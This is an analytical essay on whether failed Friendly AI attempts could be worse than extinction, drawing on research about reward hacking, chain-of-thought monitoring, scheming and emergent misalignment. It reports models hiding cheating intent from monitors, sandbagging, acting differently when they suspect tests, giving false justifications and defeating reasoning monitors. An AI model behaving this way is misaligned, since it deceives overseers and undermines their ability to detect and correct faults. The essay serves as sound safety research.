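Dai thought this plan was quite risky, since people would have about a month to supervise 50 years of work. He also worried that such AIs would be better at making AI more capable than at the philosophical side of safety. Shulman agreed that the plan carried some risk, and added that the AIs could check one another while people inspected random samples.

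Two cases from 2026 give some evidence that developers will abandon a finished or nearly finished system, even an expensive one. OpenAI cancelled its next model because it couldn't trust the model to follow the rules, according to a Digital Trends headline that appeared alongside *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*. Google gave up on Gemini 3.5 Pro after presenting it in May and planning a June release. An analyst quoted by the Czech news site iDNES.cz, in *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, thought that training a model of that class could cost up to $400 million. But OpenAI stopped after it had seen misbehavior, and the account of Google's decision mentions no safety problem. Neither case shows a developer doing what Shulman's team would have to do, which is to stop because it could not show that the design was safe, even when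 its tests had found nothing wrong.

### When a fix hides the fault

Developers regularly correct faults in AI models, so researchers can observe what a partial fix does. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read this text, and a second AI can monitor it, often for reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward in training without doing the task as its designers intended.

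OpenAI studied this in *CoT Monitoring* (2025). Its researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model, read a stronger model's reasoning during coding tasks, and found that this could be far more effective at catching cheating than watching only the actions and answers. They then used the monitor's verdict in training, reducing a model's reward when its reasoning revealed cheating. A little of this training made the models more capable and better aligned. According to ZME Science's *A New Study Reveals AI Is Hiding Its True Intent*, models given more of it kept cheating but stopped writing that they intended to.

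Anyone who judged those models by their reasoning alone would have thought the extra training had removed the problem. This is direct evidence that partial success can hide an error, although it comes from an experiment that OpenAI set up on purpose. The researchers could report the hidden cheating only because they could detect it without relying on the reasoning. A team that could not do so might have launched a model it would otherwise have held back.

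The practical lesson is to avoid shaping a model's reasoning during training. Google says in its safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it avoids training directly against its monitors and encourages the rest of the industry to keep reasoning transparent.

Leaving a model's reasoning unpenalized may not be enough to keep it informative. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports an experiment in which researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on text puzzles. They found that training pressure on the final answer alone can make the reasoning less informative. One explanation is that innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely, so training rewards both together. The note proposes using separate models for the reasoning and the answer. The experiment was small, and the effect could be much larger or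 smaller in a leading model.

Other studies find the same problem with measures that don't involve reasoning. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reused the AI Safety Gridworlds, simple test environments in which the model sees one score and the researchers keep a second, hidden score for safety. Before any training for the task, leading models did well on the visible score and worse on the hidden one. Training on the visible score reliably raised it, so a team that could see only that score would have thought its system was improving, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. Some behavior that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task.

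Retraining a system once on the bad behaviors its builders have found may not fix it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested this approach in clinical counseling and creative writing, where a reward model scores each answer by predicting what people would prefer. Retraining the reward model once on the hacks the researchers had discovered did not prevent reward hacking. The original and retrained versions were 78.48% and 78.61% accurate on a standard test, which did not reveal that either could be exploited. A method that kept finding new hacks and updating its penalties during training reduced the hacking and led to better answers. This fits Karnofsky's view that feedback matters. However, the study covered one kind of task at a time, and the researchers expect hacks to be harder to detect when training mixes many environments.

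Models also leave things out of their written reasoning when nobody has trained against that reasoning. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put hints about the answers into test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often produced false justifications for those answers.

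Those percentages probably make the reasoning look less trustworthy than it is. In July 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

### Audits and monitors that find faults

Evidence for the other side comes from Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), which describes a test in which the investigators started without knowing what was wrong. One group of researchers gave a language model the hidden objective of doing whatever it had learned that the scoring system used in training would rate highly, whether or not that was good for the user. They first taught the model about supposed flaws in such scoring systems and then trained it to exploit some of them. It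 also exploited others that the training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had picked up a general objective and not just a set of habits.

Four other teams then had three days to investigate the model, without knowing its objective or how the first group had trained it. Three found the objective by searching the training data, probing the model's behavior and examining its internal workings. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

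This is encouraging for builders, who have the kind of access that the successful teams had, but less so for outside inspectors. It also shows that a fault that is invisible in ordinary conversation can still leave traces elsewhere. But the test involved only one fault, which people had planted, and the teams knew they were looking for something. Three successes in four therefore don't establish a 75% detection rate for accidental faults. Even a true 75% rate would raise the chance of a Friendly AI in the earlier example only from 10% to 31%.

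In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported on training OpenAI's o3 model not to scheme, meaning not to secretly pursue its own goals. They taught it a set of written principles against covert behavior and had it reason about them before acting. In more than 180 test environments unlike those in its training, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

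A thirtyfold fall is a large improvement, but the researchers could not say how much of it was real. The models often wrote that they might be in a test, and when the researchers varied how strongly a model believed this, stronger belief led to better behavior. So the training may have made o3 more honest, better at recognizing tests, or both. The study also left out the most dangerous case, a model that already has a hidden goal and behaves well during training to protect it.

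This difficulty remains. In November 2026, OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. According to Exame, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in a sample of real use of OpenAI's coding agent. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the test will overstate how well they behave in real use.

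Models sometimes behave worse when they suspect a test. According to *models may behave worse when eval aware*, Google's Gemini took fewer unethical actions when it reasoned that someone was testing its conduct, but more when it took the situation for a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. A model that suspects a test can therefore look either more or less dangerous than it is. Builders learn less from the test in both cases, but only underestimating the danger leads them to launch something they shouldn't.

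Using one AI to watch another has had mixed results. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra read records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules, and it missed 19% of them. When it could also read the other model's full reasoning, it missed 51%. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) had reported research in September 2026 on a related weakness in cases where the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

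These rates describe single records. If misses were independent, a monitor with a 51% miss rate would miss all ten violations by a system that broke the rules ten times only about once in 840 cases. The institute is concerned that misses are not independent, because models from the same family may share blind spots. It could not compare other companies' models on the full reasoning, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's own models for that. OpenAI has not said how many records the comparison covered or why the monitor did worse. In other experiments from 2026, reading the reasoning exposed some problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the actions.

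OpenAI reported a more hopeful result in March 2026 in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Its researchers and colleagues at three universities gave more than 13 models instructions about their reasoning, such as solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Models that can't follow such instructions are presumably poor at disguising their reasoning too. The models succeeded between 0.1% and 36.1% of the time, with most below 10%, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. They followed comparable instructions for their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. More training that rewards verifiably correct answers made models worse at controlling their reasoning, but among models with downloadable weights, larger ones were better at it.

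This protection may already be weakening. Seven months later, thezvi summarized Google's findings as showing that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. Google and OpenAI ran different tests, so the two results don't measure a trend, but they do show that builders can't assume monitoring that worked on one model will work on the next.

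Training can also make faults easier to see. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin describe work at the company Scale on models that learn to exploit cues in a question, such as a note that a professor believes the answer is A. The researchers first trained the models to say when a cue had influenced them, rather than trying to stop them from exploiting cues. The models still learned to exploit the cues but almost always admitted it, while models with standard training usually did not. So whether a partial fix hides a fault depends on which fix the builders choose. Training in disclosure can lead a model to admit things it would learn to hide if it were penalized for admitting them.

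The newest models also cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a benchmark by the security startup Gray Swan, which gave AI agents 25 scenarios with an opportunity to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other developers cheated at least 10% of the time. Gray Swan warns that even a small rate adds up, because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. At 0.8%, a thousand opportunities would produce about eight cases of cheating. The benchmark also counts only the cheating that its designers know how to detect, so models with low scores may have switched to kinds it misses.

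### What carries over to a superintelligence

The experiments show that builders can often tell when their system is flawed, particularly if they have access to the training data and the model's internal workings. This refutes the strongest version of the premise, that builders cannot tell. There is good support for a weaker version, that some ordinary fixes make a system look better than it is and that builders who rely on a single measure will be fooled. OpenAI's study of monitored reasoning shows this, and the gridworld results show that it can happen even without hidden reasoning.

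No one can calculate d from this evidence, because these studies include only the concealed faults that somebody eventually found. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting faults themselves, so that they know how many there are to find. The 2025 audit did this, but with only one fault and four teams. A few hundred such trials, with different faults and different auditors, would be better evidence about d than any argument about reference classes.

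The largest difference between these systems and a superintelligence is that developers can still correct these systems after a fault gets past the tests. Users notice the fault and complain, and the developer trains a new version. Karnofsky's objection was about the lack of this feedback, so his 90% figure is a poor guide to present-day products. It becomes relevant again once a system is capable enough to prevent its own correction. Shulman and Christiano expected builders to learn most of what they need before that point, from weaker systems that they could still control. Yudkowsky expected systems to go from weak to strong so quickly that little of what builders had learned would carry over.

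Even a slow rise helps only if later faults resemble earlier ones, and there is reason to doubt that they will. Weak models have faults that their makers can understand, and the planted objective in Anthropic's audit could be stated in a sentence. A system much more capable than its auditors might recognize tests more reliably and have goals that nobody knows how to describe. Better AI auditors could partly compensate, as Shulman hoped, but not if they share the blind spots of the systems they inspect.

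How much this matters depends on how often attempts succeed. If one design in ten is Friendly and a check catches 90% of the flawed ones, a design that passes still has a 47% chance of being a disaster. If nine in ten are Friendly, the chance falls to about 1%.

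## Whether an almost friendly AI is worse than an indifferent one

An indifferent AI has no interest in keeping anyone alive. A near miss is an AI whose goals come close to human values but differ in a way that makes the outcome terrible. It might have an interest in keeping people alive in misery.

Many people accept that some lives are worse than death. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom rated being unable to get out of bed or needing a feeding tube as worse than death. The patients were judging imagined conditions, and people who live with those conditions may feel differently. Sotala and Gloor argue that a civilization can also suffer a fate worse than its own end. They define a suffering risk as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale,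 far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. By one estimate they cite, a single star could support 10^25 minds, so misery in even a small fraction of a spacefaring civilization would exceed all the suffering in history.

### The designs around a Friendly AI

For the argument to hold, terrible outcomes must be possible, and the designs that produce them must be concentrated near Friendly AI. A team that tries to build Friendly AI and fails would then be more likely to cause such an outcome than a team that never tries. An early version of the argument is *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, a 2012 LessWrong post by a game developer who had seen a lot of software go wrong. The post describes an AI that truly loves humanity but decides, through reasoning too long for anyone to follow, that people would be better off dead, and releases a virus that makes everyone intensely happy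 until they die. Another AI cuts people's brains apart because the two halves want slightly different things, and a third gives everyone permanent artificial pleasure.

These examples are disturbing, but most of them don't show that an almost friendly AI is worse than an indifferent one. Only the divided brains look clearly worse than death. The virus causes extinction with a pleasant ending, which is hardly worse than being turned into paperclips. Many people would hate the idea of permanent artificial pleasure, but it isn't obvious that they would rather everyone died.

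The developer's second argument was that an indifferent AI might leave people alone. Evolution had no friendliness in it, yet it produced humans, who protect endangered animals and sign treaties on whaling. An AI with no special interest in people might likewise spare them, even if that meant giving up a little. But an AI whose only goal is to help people will certainly do something to them, and if that goal has a bug, what it does may be horrible.

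Other commenters were unconvinced. One replied that almost anything an AI might want to do takes resources, and that people and their planet are the nearest supply. Another pointed out that humans are bound to find the human goal system fairly decent because they judge it by their own goals. Both are good replies. Evolution is also a single case, and the way humans treat animals in factory farms is a less encouraging example of human behavior.

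A commenter restated the argument in three steps. First, designs that come close to Friendly AI can be much worse for people than an AI that just kills them. Second, people will almost certainly build either a bad random AI or a monstrous almost-Friendly one, even when they believe the design is good, because of coding mistakes, small conceptual errors and bad decisions under stress. Third, it is therefore not obvious that pushing toward Friendly AI helps.

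The second step originally mentioned only the monstrous kind of failure. Another reader objected that people weren't competent enough to be sure of getting that close to a friendly AI, and were far more likely to build one that simply killed everyone. Once the step allows for both kinds of failure, the argument depends on how likely each is, and nobody in the thread had an estimate.

In another thread, someone asked Wei Dai whether he knew a better argument that a failed attempt could be worse than extinction. The answer was to picture an attempt at Friendly AI as a circle of uncertainty around the target. If AIs that cause worse-than-extinction outcomes cluster near the target, that circle covers more of them than the circle for an attempt that ignored Friendliness would. When someone asked for more detail on the clustering, the reply was that it seemed obvious.

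The answer is less obvious than that, because much depends on the size of the circle. A very accurate team will usually hit the target, and a very inaccurate one will scatter its attempts so widely that few land near it. The game developer noted that in many dimensions a ball fills only a tiny share of the cube around it, and took this as a warning about how many ways there are to go wrong. A circle fills 79% of the square around it and a ball fills 52% of its cube, but the ten-dimensional equivalent fills only 0.25%. If the terrible designs lie inside the ball and a team's errors spread evenly through the cube, nearly every miss falls outside the ball, which is reassuring. But nobody knows how the errors would spread, or what the dimensions are.

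One commenter described four ways an AI could narrowly miss being friendly. It might lack an essential value, have a false one, weigh the right values wrongly, or misapply them. The commenter's favorite example was an AI that mistakes unconscious programs for conscious ones and replaces humanity with a simulated utopia that nobody experiences. The commenter said this wasn't really worse than extinction, because in the extreme case humanity would be extinct.

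The institute did not treat the question as settled either. In the October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Luke Muehlhauser wanted to know how AIs worse than paperclip maximisers are distributed around Friendly ones, and how much extra work it takes to get past them. He did not expect to find out through philosophical reflection and hoped to learn by trying to build the systems, which is an uncomfortable answer for someone still deciding whether to try at all.

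Stuart Armstrong, in *Indifferent vs false-friendly AIs*, gives a reason to fear near misses that applies only if several powerful AIs coexist. His example of a false-friendly AI is one that wants to keep humans safe and so entombs everyone in bunkers, lobotomised and on medical drips. Suppose that one truly Friendly AI has to bargain with many indifferent ones. The indifferent AIs want resources, so they may let the Friendly AI have a single galaxy, where people live happily. A false-friendly AI would object to the way those people live, because they take risks that a bunker would prevent. It and the Friendly AI might then compromise by half lobotomising people.

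A reader suggested that a large group of false-friendly AIs might together produce a tolerable outcome, with one protecting safety, another freedom and another fun. Armstrong expected them to agree on something like the bunkers, with a small part of each brain left running to make repeated choices that technically counted as freedom. He advised that a team that might fail should at least try to fail in a way that leaves room for someone else's Friendly AI.

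### A flipped sign and misconfigured minds

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, has analyzed near misses in more detail on his website Reducing Suffering. In his simplest case, SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect description of human values as a function V, which scores every possible future. Its makers tell it to maximise V, but a stray cosmic ray reverses one sign in its memory, and it maximises −V instead. It now seeks the future with the lowest score, which is by definition the worst one it can reach.

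Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with errors caused by cosmic rays. He is somewhat more worried about people making the mistake themselves, though independent teams could check one another's work. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to warn a colleague that an email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. A correct reply or a meaningless one would have been harmless, but the almost correct reply caused damage.

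In SignFlip, describing human values more accurately makes the outcome worse. If people persuade the builders to include insect suffering in V, the reversed AI has a reason to create tormented insects that it would not otherwise have created.

In Tomasik's other case, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its definition of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it creates vast numbers of minds with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. He expects far less suffering per mind here than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any. This mistake is more plausible than a reversed goal, since the builders only have to get the definition slightly wrong. But it can happen only if they ask for a universe full of new minds, so a more modest request would avoid it.

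Tomasik then considers how the risk of a near miss changes with the amount of alignment research. With no research, he assumes the result is something like a paperclip maximiser, whose goals are far from human values, so the risk is about zero. With perfect research, the AI is fully aligned, so the risk is zero. The risk peaks somewhere in between. He compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most at some rate in the middle. Whether a little more research raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the peak the world is on, and he doesn't claim to know which.

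The curve shows only the risk from near misses, and Tomasik doubts that these would cause more suffering overall than other AIs would. A paperclip maximiser might run simulations of people or animals in terrible pain because the results were useful, and nothing in its goals would discourage this. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have learned enough of human values to avoid causing the worst suffering. A near miss might also have such a distorted idea of consciousness that it created few conscious beings. He still thinks SignFlip and more realistic cases like it could be bad enough to outweigh these considerations, even if very unlikely, but he has no firm opinion.

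### Keeping the worst designs far away

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Yudkowsky accepted that some designs for a Friendly AI are dangerously close to the worst possible design. He used "hyperexistential risk" to mean the risk of an outcome worse than a quick death for everyone, and proposed that an AI's design should be far from any design that poses such a risk. An AI that contains the full value function V violates this principle because it already has everything an AI maximising −V would need except the minus sign.

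Besides errors inside the AI, extortion by others is a danger. The most effective way to extort something from an AI that maximises V is to threaten to bring about the future it ranks lowest. An AI that is vulnerable to extortion therefore gives others a reason to prepare to carry out that threat, even if its own goals never change.

A tempting solution is to give the AI a decoy by adding a second function W to its utility function V, so that U = V + W. W gives an enormous negative score to something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If the sign of U flips, the AI fills the universe with those pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would also threaten to print the paper instead of threatening to torture anyone.

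Yudkowsky thought this would fail, because an AI able to improve itself would see that the paper was a danger only because U mentioned it, since nobody would otherwise write that string. The AI could best prevent the event by building a successor without W, which would remove the protection. The builders might instead choose an event they don't care about that would occasionally happen anyway, so that deleting W wouldn't prevent it. They would have to give W just enough weight that the AI made a small effort to prevent the event without neglecting V.

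He preferred not to put V in the AI at all. An early system could carry out limited tasks and avoid every large effect on the world that its operators had not approved. It would therefore avoid terrible effects without containing a description of which ones are worst. If the sign of its objective flipped, it might still kill everyone, but it would have no information about what people fear more than death. If it learned from labeled examples, people could give death and anything worse the same "bad" label.

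Yudkowsky thought builders could reasonably try to stay far away from fates worse than death, which are a much smaller target because an AI would have to single out particular terrible outcomes. He did not think they could stay as far from ordinary extinction, because an AI powerful enough to save the world could also destroy it if somebody removed its restraints. He compared this to a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 to get 34 but is only a small change away from answering −34. People accept this and work to prevent the error.

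The argument is strong against trying to give the first powerful AI a complete account of human values, which is close to what Friendly AI originally meant. It is much weaker against trying to build safe AI at all, because a team can choose a design that fewer small mistakes would make terrible.

The advice is harder to follow with language models, though, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which includes detailed accounts of what people dread, and a builder can't easily keep that knowledge out. Yudkowsky was concerned with information that the AI's goals can use, and a model may know what torture is without having any goal that refers to it. Researchers can test whether a small change in training can connect that knowledge to the model's behavior.

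### How bad a near miss would have to be

Let success be worth 1 and extinction 0, and let a near miss be worth −K. Suppose that an attempt has probability s of success and probability n of a near miss, and otherwise ends in extinction. Its expected value is

s − nK

An indifferent AI is worth 0, so the attempt is better only if s is greater than nK. With s = 0.1 and n = 0.001, the break-even value of K is 100. Someone who thinks a near miss is 50 times as bad as success is good should favor the attempt, and someone who thinks it is 200 times as bad should oppose it. With these probabilities, only about one failure in 900 is a near miss. If one failure in nine were a near miss, n would be 0.1 and the break-even value would fall to 1.

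K depends partly on a person's ethics. Sotala and Gloor describe classical utilitarians as thinking that 10^20 miserable lives are as bad as 10^20 happy ones are good. On that view, K is about 1 if a near miss and a success are equal in scale and intensity, and an attempt with a 10% chance of success is worthwhile if the chance of a near miss is below 10%. Other people believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. For them, no finite K is large enough, and any chance of a near miss that includes torture outweighs any chance of success.

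Tomasik's calculation implies a very large K for someone who cares only about preventing suffering. He supposes, for illustration, that the future will by default contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. Preventing all of it would avert a millionth of the maximum, while SignFlip would add nearly the whole maximum, so K is about a million. On this calculation, if the probability of SignFlip is more than one in a million, it would be better if nobody had taught the AI to care about suffering. Tomasik doesn't endorse this conclusion, and thinks that concern about suffering probably does good by leading people to study such problems.

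Some LessWrong commenters have argued that K is large because a good future needs many things to go right, whereas one thing can ruin it. For example, someone who has friends, freedom and interesting work but is in constant agony does not have a good life. But the need for many things to go right makes a bad future more likely, which raises n, without by itself making that future worse. A better argument for a large K is that people may care more about some harms than about the corresponding benefits. One commenter thought a universe of suffering insects would be very bad, but a universe of happy insects would not be very good.

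The next table combines the trade-off with Tomasik's curve. The probabilities are invented, but as on the curve, near misses become more common and then rarer as research improves.

| Amount of alignment work | Success (s) | Near miss (n) | Break-even K | Value if K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| A little | 0.05 | 0.002 | 25 | −0.15 |
| More | 0.30 | 0.004 | 75 | −0.10 |
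| Thorough | 0.90 | 0.001 | 900 | +0.80 |

If K is 100, a little work is worse than none, but thorough work is much better. Going from a little work to more doubles the chance of a near miss but still raises the expected value, because success becomes so much more likely. Someone on the rising side of Tomasik's curve therefore can't conclude that further research is harmful. It raises the expected value if the gain in s is greater than K times the increase in n.

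The comparison with an indifferent AI also assumes that everyone else would build an indifferent AI. If others have a 5% chance of building a Friendly AI and no chance of a near miss, leaving it to them has an expected value of 0.05, and the break-even K for the team with s = 0.1 and n = 0.001 falls from 100 to 50. If the others also have a 0.0005 chance of a near miss, the break-even K returns to 100. If others are at least as likely as the team to produce a near miss, and less likely to succeed, the team's attempt is better than leaving it to them for any value of K.

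This last possibility deserves more attention than it got in 2012. One commenter on the draft mentioned Ben Goertzel's point that nobody is trying to build a random AI, and added that any AI that reaches a general level will probably have some built-in representation of people. Today's developers, including those who care little about safety, train their models on human writing and reward them for answers that people like. Their failures may not look like paperclip maximisers. If so, a careful team wouldn't bring n down to zero by giving up its attempt.

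### The sign error of 2019

Few real AI failures resemble Tomasik's cases, but OpenAI once made a sign error much like the one in SignFlip. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how its researchers used human feedback to adjust a language model with 774 million parameters, tiny by current standards. People compared samples of text, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and the researchers trained the language model to write text that scored well. To keep it from producing strange text with a high score, they subtracted a penalty for moving away from natural language. In simplified form, training maximised

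r − βD

where r is the predicted score, D measures how far the model has drifted from its original way of writing, and β sets the size of the penalty.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a code change reversed the sign of the reward, which would usually have produced incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals evidently cancelled out for the penalty, so training maximised −r − βD. The model still wrote natural English, but training pushed it towards the lowest possible score. The researchers found the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

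"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward used to train a language model. The researchers had told human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. They were asleep while it trained and found out only when the run had finished.

Yudkowsky's advice about labels fits this case well. The raters had instructions to treat one kind of text as especially bad, and the reversed model learned to produce that kind. If the raters had given the same low score to everything they disliked, the model would still have written bad text, but its training would not have favored that kind in particular.

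The episode prompted a forum post titled *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*. The poster had assumed that the worst outcomes would need a kind of negative miracle, and now wondered whether an ordinary programming mistake might be enough. One commenter thought a sign error would be easier to notice than most other errors. That seems right, because a model that does the opposite of what its makers want will fail almost any test they give it, rather than succeed well enough to hide the fault. The danger would be greater if the error happened after launch, or if the system became powerful during an unmonitored training run.

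The bug shows that a small mistake can turn a system trained to do well by human standards into one that does as badly as possible by the same standards. But we can't tell from it how often such mistakes would go uncorrected in a more important project, and the harm was limited to some obscene text.

A drug-discovery company later made a similar reversal on purpose. Its researchers took software that normally helped find safe medicines and used it to look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, the software came up with one of the deadliest known nerve agents and many other molecules that it rated as deadlier.

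### Models that turn bad after narrow training

Emergent misalignment gives more systematic evidence about how close good and bad goals are. It occurs when a model fine-tuned (trained further) on bad behavior in one narrow area then behaves badly in many unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues brought the effect to wide attention in 2025 with models they had trained to write insecure code.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three models fine-tuned narrowly on medicine, finance or sports. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its training area, with eight answers per question. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

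They also measured how much more likely each model had become to give a fixed bad answer instead of a good one. All three models had shifted toward the bad answer in nine of ten held-out pairs. The medical model had written these bad answers, so the other two had become more likely to give its kind of bad answer as well as their own. This suggests that different narrow faults push a model in a similar general direction, though ten pairs is a small sample.

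Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that, after narrow training, some questions brought out much worse behavior than others. They could predict part of this pattern from the model's internal activity as it read each question before the training. So the training seems to build on distinctions the model already makes. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better in general, and found no strong example.

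The experiment closest to SignFlip involves the reward models that developers use to score answers in training. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from one area, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. The models then preferred harmful answers on general questions too. In a control experiment, both answers in each pair were sound medical advice and the more polite one was marked as better. That training did not create a preference for harm, so the content of the pairs caused the change, not the extra training itself.

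The same 1,000 pairs had much less effect on the language models from which the reward models had been built. This difference is worrying for developers because an error in a reward model can spread to every model that learns from it. A developer who used a corrupted reward model to train a more capable system would reward that system for harm in areas that the original error did not involve.

These results support part of the design-space argument. Training on a thousand examples can give a mostly well-behaved model broadly bad preferences, without anyone describing those preferences in full. Training it to behave badly in one area is enough, because it already has some general distinction between helpful and harmful answers. This is roughly the closeness between V and −V that Yudkowsky warned about, in a cruder form.

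These studies are much weaker evidence that a failed attempt would lead to something worse than extinction. The researchers deliberately rewarded harm, whereas a team attempting a Friendly AI would reward what it believed was good. The three models in the first study still gave acceptable answers at least about two-thirds of the time, so they were not single-mindedly pursuing the worst outcome. A model that recommends dangerous medicine also isn't trying to keep people alive in torment, and if an AI like that became extremely powerful, it might simply kill everyone.

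The shared direction may also help builders. If training on a few bad examples makes a model worse in general, training on good examples might make it better in general, and a team wouldn't have to specify every value separately. That would raise s as well as n. The trade-off depends on which would rise more, and the experiments don't show this.

### Weaker AIs that still need people

So far we have assumed that an indifferent AI would kill people quickly. *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a March 2026 LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), challenges this assumption for AIs that are only just powerful enough to defeat humanity. A far superior AI could kill everyone in hours or days, but a weaker one would have to fight a long war with cruder weapons, and most of the suffering would happen before it won.

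A less capable AI might also need people afterwards. The post compares them to farm animals, which people keep because they can't yet make meat and leather as cheaply in other ways. An AI that couldn't yet build good enough robots might keep human workers. If its training had left it with a distorted preference about people, it might use real people to satisfy that preference because it couldn't make substitutes. A more capable AI could do without real people, although its substitutes might suffer too if they were conscious.

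The post's mechanism is plausible, but the suffering it would cause is mostly temporary. The AI would need human workers only until it could build better machines, which may happen quickly if it keeps improving. Tomasik's worst cases, by contrast, involve suffering that fills galaxies and never stops. The post's argument also makes little difference for an AI that wants people to suffer, since a weak one would eventually become strong, and the suffering it caused before then would be a small part of the total.

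The post recommends delaying any failure until AI is more capable, even for people who expect alignment to fail in the end. It also considers an important objection that a weak AI might rebel and lose, giving people a warning that might help them prevent all later disasters. The argument about suffering applies only if the AI wins, so whether delay is better depends on how likely a weak AI is to lose and how well people would use the warning.

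This extra suffering matters less to the choice between attempting and not attempting than it first seems, because it can follow anyone's failure. Suppose every ordinary failure, the team's or a rival's, has a value of −0.05 instead of 0. If s = 0.1, n = 0.001, and rivals would otherwise certainly fail in the ordinary way, the break-even K rises only from 100 to about 105. K would change more if one side's failures tended to happen at a lower level of capability than the other's.

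## Whether safety measures make the eventual failure larger

The post on weaker AIs recommends delaying any failure until AI is more capable. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue almost the opposite in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*. They assume that AI threatens humanity's existence. If AI is also bound to fail at some point, they reason, then safety measures that postpone the failure can do harm, because they give AI time to grow more powerful and the failure then does more damage.

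Yudkowsky and his critics mostly pictured a single AI that determines the future once its makers launch it. Cappelen and colleagues picture AI that is already in use, keeps getting stronger and can fail more than once, which is closer to how AI has developed so far.

### The climber who asks for chalk

Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. If you refuse, she will soon fall and break a few bones, but if you give it to her, she will climb higher first and the fall may kill her. Chalk is a safety device, but giving it to her would be irresponsible.

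The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide safety measures. Apart from the certainty of failure, the premises are only about expected outcomes, so a few lucky cases don't refute them. A fall from a high cliff onto pillows may hurt less than a fall from a low one onto spikes, but higher falls are still worse on average.

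Cappelen and colleagues define a failure of AI as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to every safety measure, since sterilizing a scalpel doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time and locking a door doesn't produce more powerful burglars. They present the argument as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, and the reader has to decide which premise to give up.

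### A worked example

Suppose a failure in year t does t² units of damage, so that a failure in the third year is nine times as bad as one in the first. Suppose also that AI has a 50% chance of failing each year without a safety measure and a 25% chance with it. These numbers are invented to show what the conclusion depends on.

| How long the danger lasts | Failures counted | Expected damage without the measure | Expected damage with it |
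|---|---|---|---|
| No end | First only | 6 | 28 |
| Three years | First only | 2.63 | 2.27 |
| Four years | First only | 3.63 | 3.95 |
| Three years | All | 7 | 3.5 |

With no end date and a constant yearly failure chance p, the expected damage at the first failure is (2 − p)/p², which gives 6 and 28. For a limited period, we add up the years one at a time. Over three years without the measure, that is

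(0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 4) + (0.125 × 9) = 2.63

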